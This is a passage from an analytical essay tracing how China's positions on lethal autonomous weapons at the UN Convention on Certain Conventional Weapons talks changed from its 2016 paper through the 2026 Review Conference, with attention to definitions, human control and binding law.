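Campaigners often connect this with the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and is now also in Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty rule covers a case, the clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that LAWS could violate both because they would lack compassion and kill without meaningful human control. Some lawyers think a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends these principles, while others use the principles only to interpret existing rules.

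Schmitt was unconvinced by the point about compassion because emotions have also driven people to commit atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. His objection concerns how soldiers and machines behave, so it does not affect the argument from dignity. More generally, revulsion may be a poor guide to law. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points to an anomaly in Protocol IV, which bans lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that burn them to death.

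China did not mention dignity or the Martens Clause in its paper, although it cited the treaty that contains the clause. Its delegate had come closer to this kind of objection in 2015 by warning of "cold-blooded killing". In 2016 China based its case on the consequences of using LAWS, which left it free to accept them later if they improved.

### The call for caution

China called on states, "pending an appropriate solution", to be cautious in using LAWS and especially to prevent their indiscriminate use against civilians. This falls well short of a moratorium, under which states would stop using the weapons, and perhaps stop building them, until they agreed on rules. China assumed that states would go on using them and did not ask them to limit development, production or sales. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians, so states already had to do the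 one specific thing China asked for.

States had gone further with blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck notes that in the final declaration of the Review Conference that produced Protocol IV, they expressed their desire that all states respect the protocol's main provisions even before it entered into force. That declaration was not binding either, but governments had an agreed text to follow. No agreed text on LAWS existed in 2016, so each government could decide for itself what counted as caution.

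## How far have China's later positions kept to the paper?

China has kept some positions from the 2016 paper and dropped others without announcing it. It still wants states to agree on a definition before they negotiate, and still supports some kind of binding law made within the CCW. But since 2018 it has proposed banning only a very small class of weapons. By 2022 it also wanted governments to set their own rules for the rest, although in 2016 it had complained that national checks varied from state to state.

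| | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | States should agree on one first | Five characteristics | The same five, now marking out "unacceptable" weapons | States should agree on one first; joined consensus on a broad one |
| Human role | Wanted a strict definition | Human involvement prevents indiscriminate killing | "Always under human control" | AI should be "controllable" |
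| Binding law | A protocol on use | A ban on use, not on development or production | A ban on "unacceptable" weapons, national measures for others | An instrument "when the conditions are mature" |
| Forum | CCW | CCW | CCW | CCW |

### The five characteristics of 2018

China offered its own account of LAWS at the GGE's second meeting, in April 2018. According to Reaching Critical Will, it listed five characteristics that it felt any definition ought to include. Kania quoted them from the working paper that China submitted:

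1. Lethality.
2. Autonomy, meaning that no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. "Impossibility for termination", so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution, meaning that it learns by itself and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

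China argued in 2016 that LAWS would kill indiscriminately because they could not tell soldiers from civilians. It later made indiscriminate killing part of its definition of LAWS. The 2016 argument was then true by definition, and weapons that could tell soldiers from civilians no longer counted as LAWS.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, neither the ship's missile defence nor the loitering munition discussed earlier qualifies. The crew can switch off the ship's gun, and the munition attacks only what matches its target description, so it does not kill regardless of target. Existing law would already forbid a weapon with all five, and it is hard to see why any army would want one, since it would be about as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

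Kania pointed out that a failsafe, or even limited human involvement, would exclude a weapon from the definition. She compared that definition with a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that fits the military's definition distinguishes between targets, so it lacks the diplomats' fourth characteristic.

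### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018, the last day of the meeting, China's delegation said it wished to "negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners asked what this covered, and Wareham reported that the delegation said China supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them. The campaign added China to its list of states that supported a ban, which reached 26 at that meeting. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law, so China was still the only permanent member of the Security Council in favour of it.

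That same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania thought the coincidence suggested that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. That is probably right, but China had not promised to stop building them, and Protocol IV, which it took as its model, does not ban production.

China's 2018 statement was firmer than its 2016 paper, in which it had not explicitly asked for a ban. But China had published its five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons only days before the statement, and if those defined what was banned, the ban would apply to almost no weapons.

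Accounts differ on whether China still supported binding law in its April 2018 working paper. Kania found that China had left out the 2016 sentence supporting a protocol and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". Others describe China's support that year as continuous. The disagreement matters less because China called for a new protocol later that week, in its statement of 13 April. Still, the omission suggests that China had not settled on a single message, or that the paper and the statement were prepared under different instructions.

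### From autonomous weapons to military AI

In December 2021 China took a position paper on military AI, a broader subject than lethal autonomous weapons, to the Sixth Review Conference. The paper covered research, development, deployment and use, as Xinhua reported, and in it China called for an "effective governance regime" to prevent disasters. Ambassador Li Song told the conference that countries, "especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post. He added that China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority.

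Li's call for restraint in developing LAWS went further than the 2016 paper, in which China asked for caution only in their use. But it was only an appeal, and he left each government to decide what restraint meant.

### Does the 2022 ban require all five characteristics?

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, submitted to the GGE in August 2022, largely supports critics' frequent claim that China would ban only weapons with all five characteristics.

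China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five from 2018. In the next paragraph, it wrote that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" posed significant humanitarian risks, and that states "could consider" following Protocol IV and working towards a legal instrument to prohibit them. It did not propose banning weapons with only four of the characteristics, although "not limited to" could suggest a flexible list when read alone. If the phrase means that further characteristics might be required, the banned class would be even smaller.

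China set a demanding test for acceptable weapons, which must always be under human control, allow people to suspend them at any time, and comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Critics therefore go too far if they conclude that China accepts every weapon that doesn't meet all five criteria for unacceptable ones. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University writing for the Lieber Institute, comes close to this when he argues that such weapons may include autonomy as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement.

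Many weapons fall between the "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories. One example is a loitering munition that hunts only tanks but that nobody can recall after launch. It does not kill regardless of target, so it is not unacceptable, but nobody can suspend it, so it is not acceptable either. China did not explain what should happen to such weapons, which are the ones armies are most likely to buy.

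China made some progress on definition. In 2018 it had used the five characteristics to determine whether a weapon was a LAWS, but in 2022 it used them only to determine whether states should ban it, and described the subject of the talks more broadly as "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". It also returned to the distinctions it had drawn in 2016 and revised one of them, contrasting anti-personnel weapons with "anti-equipment" ones instead of "auxiliary" ones. This makes more sense and may be what it had meant in 2016.

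China's position on national discretion has moved furthest from the 2016 paper. In 2022 China wrote that countries should decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for acceptable weapons, according to their national situation. It warned that general prohibitions or restrictions might undermine legitimate defence. It still wanted operators and developers to be trained, and it suggested that states write ethical norms "as a priority". But binding rules would cover only weapons with all five characteristics. Nearly everything an army might use would be left to the kind of national self-regulation that China had found inadequate in 2016.

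### Does China champion "meaningful human control"?

Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako also claims that China has "held to a clear line" in the GGE that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control. He doesn't take China's stance at face value, and calls it a mistake to see China as a leading defender of humanitarian law. But China had dismissed the phrase "meaningful human control" as vague in 2016, so the phrase doesn't describe its position well.

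China's later texts generally leave out the word "meaningful". The state newspaper China Daily summarised the 2021 paper as requiring that weapon systems "remain under human control". The 2022 wording was "always under human control", and in October 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs used nearly the same words as the 2021 summary. Mako is therefore right that China insists on human control, but he describes its position in the campaigners' terms.

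Campaigners usually want a person to make or closely supervise the decision to attack a particular target. China instead asked in 2022 for "necessary human-machine interaction" over a weapon's whole life cycle and for the ability to suspend the weapon. An operator who watches a swarm choose its own targets and can call it off would probably meet China's request. Mako similarly compares China's position to supervision "on the loop", where a person monitors the machine without approving each attack.

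China has still not supplied the strict definition it asked for in 2016. Its most concrete proposal is that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which would rule out many munitions that lose contact with their operators. But China did not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene, or how much that person must know about the target.

### "When the conditions are mature"

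In October 2025, China restated its support for a legally binding instrument on LAWS at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature". China said states should first seek consensus on working characterisations and the scope of regulation, and called the CCW the most appropriate forum.

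China later restated its 2016 position, making explicit that negotiations had to wait for a definition.

On 6 November 2025, about a week after the ministry published that statement, the same committee voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument before the Seventh Review Conference. It passed with 156 votes in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute. China may have abstained because it supports a treaty in principle but does not want to be hurried, or it might equally have objected to particular wording.

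Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual meeting of CCW parties supported the GGE's discussions and expressed hope for "substantive progress as soon as possible". It did not mention a binding instrument on LAWS. The omission is not necessarily a retreat, because much of the paper concerned mine clearance and China's record in the CCW, and China had given its view on binding law only a month before.

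The next vote came on 29 October 2026, on a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported 163 votes in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstentions. China therefore did not vote against the resolution, but Løvold does not name the states that abstained, so his report does not show whether China moved from abstaining to voting in favour.

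By then China's conditions looked closer to being met. The GGE had adopted a working characterisation of LAWS in September, with China joining the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript of that month's preparatory meeting, the group had also agreed on a set of elements for an instrument, but had not settled whether it would be binding. China could still argue that the scope of regulation was unsettled, but it had a weaker case for saying that states had no agreed starting point.

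### The Seventh Review Conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on LAWS, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Løvold noted that seven countries from different regions had proposed finishing a year earlier. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters of binding law.

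Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold reported that by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", but it seemed unclear to everyone what that would mean, since the treaty it would come under is already a framework. That evening, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

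The states that wanted a treaty kept making concessions through the night. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text contained neither, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open. The talks will run for two more years, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

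Løvold blames Russia and the United States for this outcome and does not mention China in his account of the bargaining. China therefore probably didn't lead the resistance, but this doesn't show that it pushed for a negotiating mandate. A government that was waiting for conditions to mature could have accepted either wording. The outcome also suits China's stated preferences fairly well, since the work stays in the CCW, proceeds by consensus and does not yet restrict any weapon.

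### Why has China taken this line?

Kania interpreted the 2018 position as "strategic ambiguity". By supporting a ban but defining the weapons it would cover very narrowly, China could side with the states that wanted a ban and remain free to develop autonomous weapons. She also suggested that China may have wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion. This is plausible because Chinese military thinkers see law partly as a tool for restricting an opponent, but that doesn't show that the diplomats in Geneva had this aim.

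In a Lieber Institute article, Mako makes the more specific charge that because the ban would cover only weapons that meet all five criteria, it would exclude many autonomous systems China is developing, even if some could not reliably tell civilians from combatants. The paper's wording supports his claim about the ban's effect. In August 2026, China asked the GGE to delete a sentence that it feared would cover ordinary missiles, which is also some evidence about its motive. But that was also a reasonable drafting concern, and China accepted a far broader characterisation a few days later. It may have found this easy to accept because the characterisation described weapons without banning any.

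Chinese delegates to the GGE gave a different explanation in interviews with academics. They did not consider the definition narrow, because technology was advancing so fast that weapons without any human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a fair answer to the objection that such weapons are science fiction, but it covers only one of the five characteristics. A future weapon could operate without human oversight and still fall outside the ban because it attacked selectively or could be switched off.

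The narrowness also has a less cynical explanation, which comes partly from Kania herself. She thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because it values centralised command and is reluctant to give even its own officers much independence. It is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, and a Chinese chatbot had already gone offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Party. China may sincerely want to ban weapons that nobody can stop while keeping those its commanders can stop. Such a ban would require China to give up very little, and as long as Russia and the United States block negotiations, it doesn't have to show whether it would accept a broader one.
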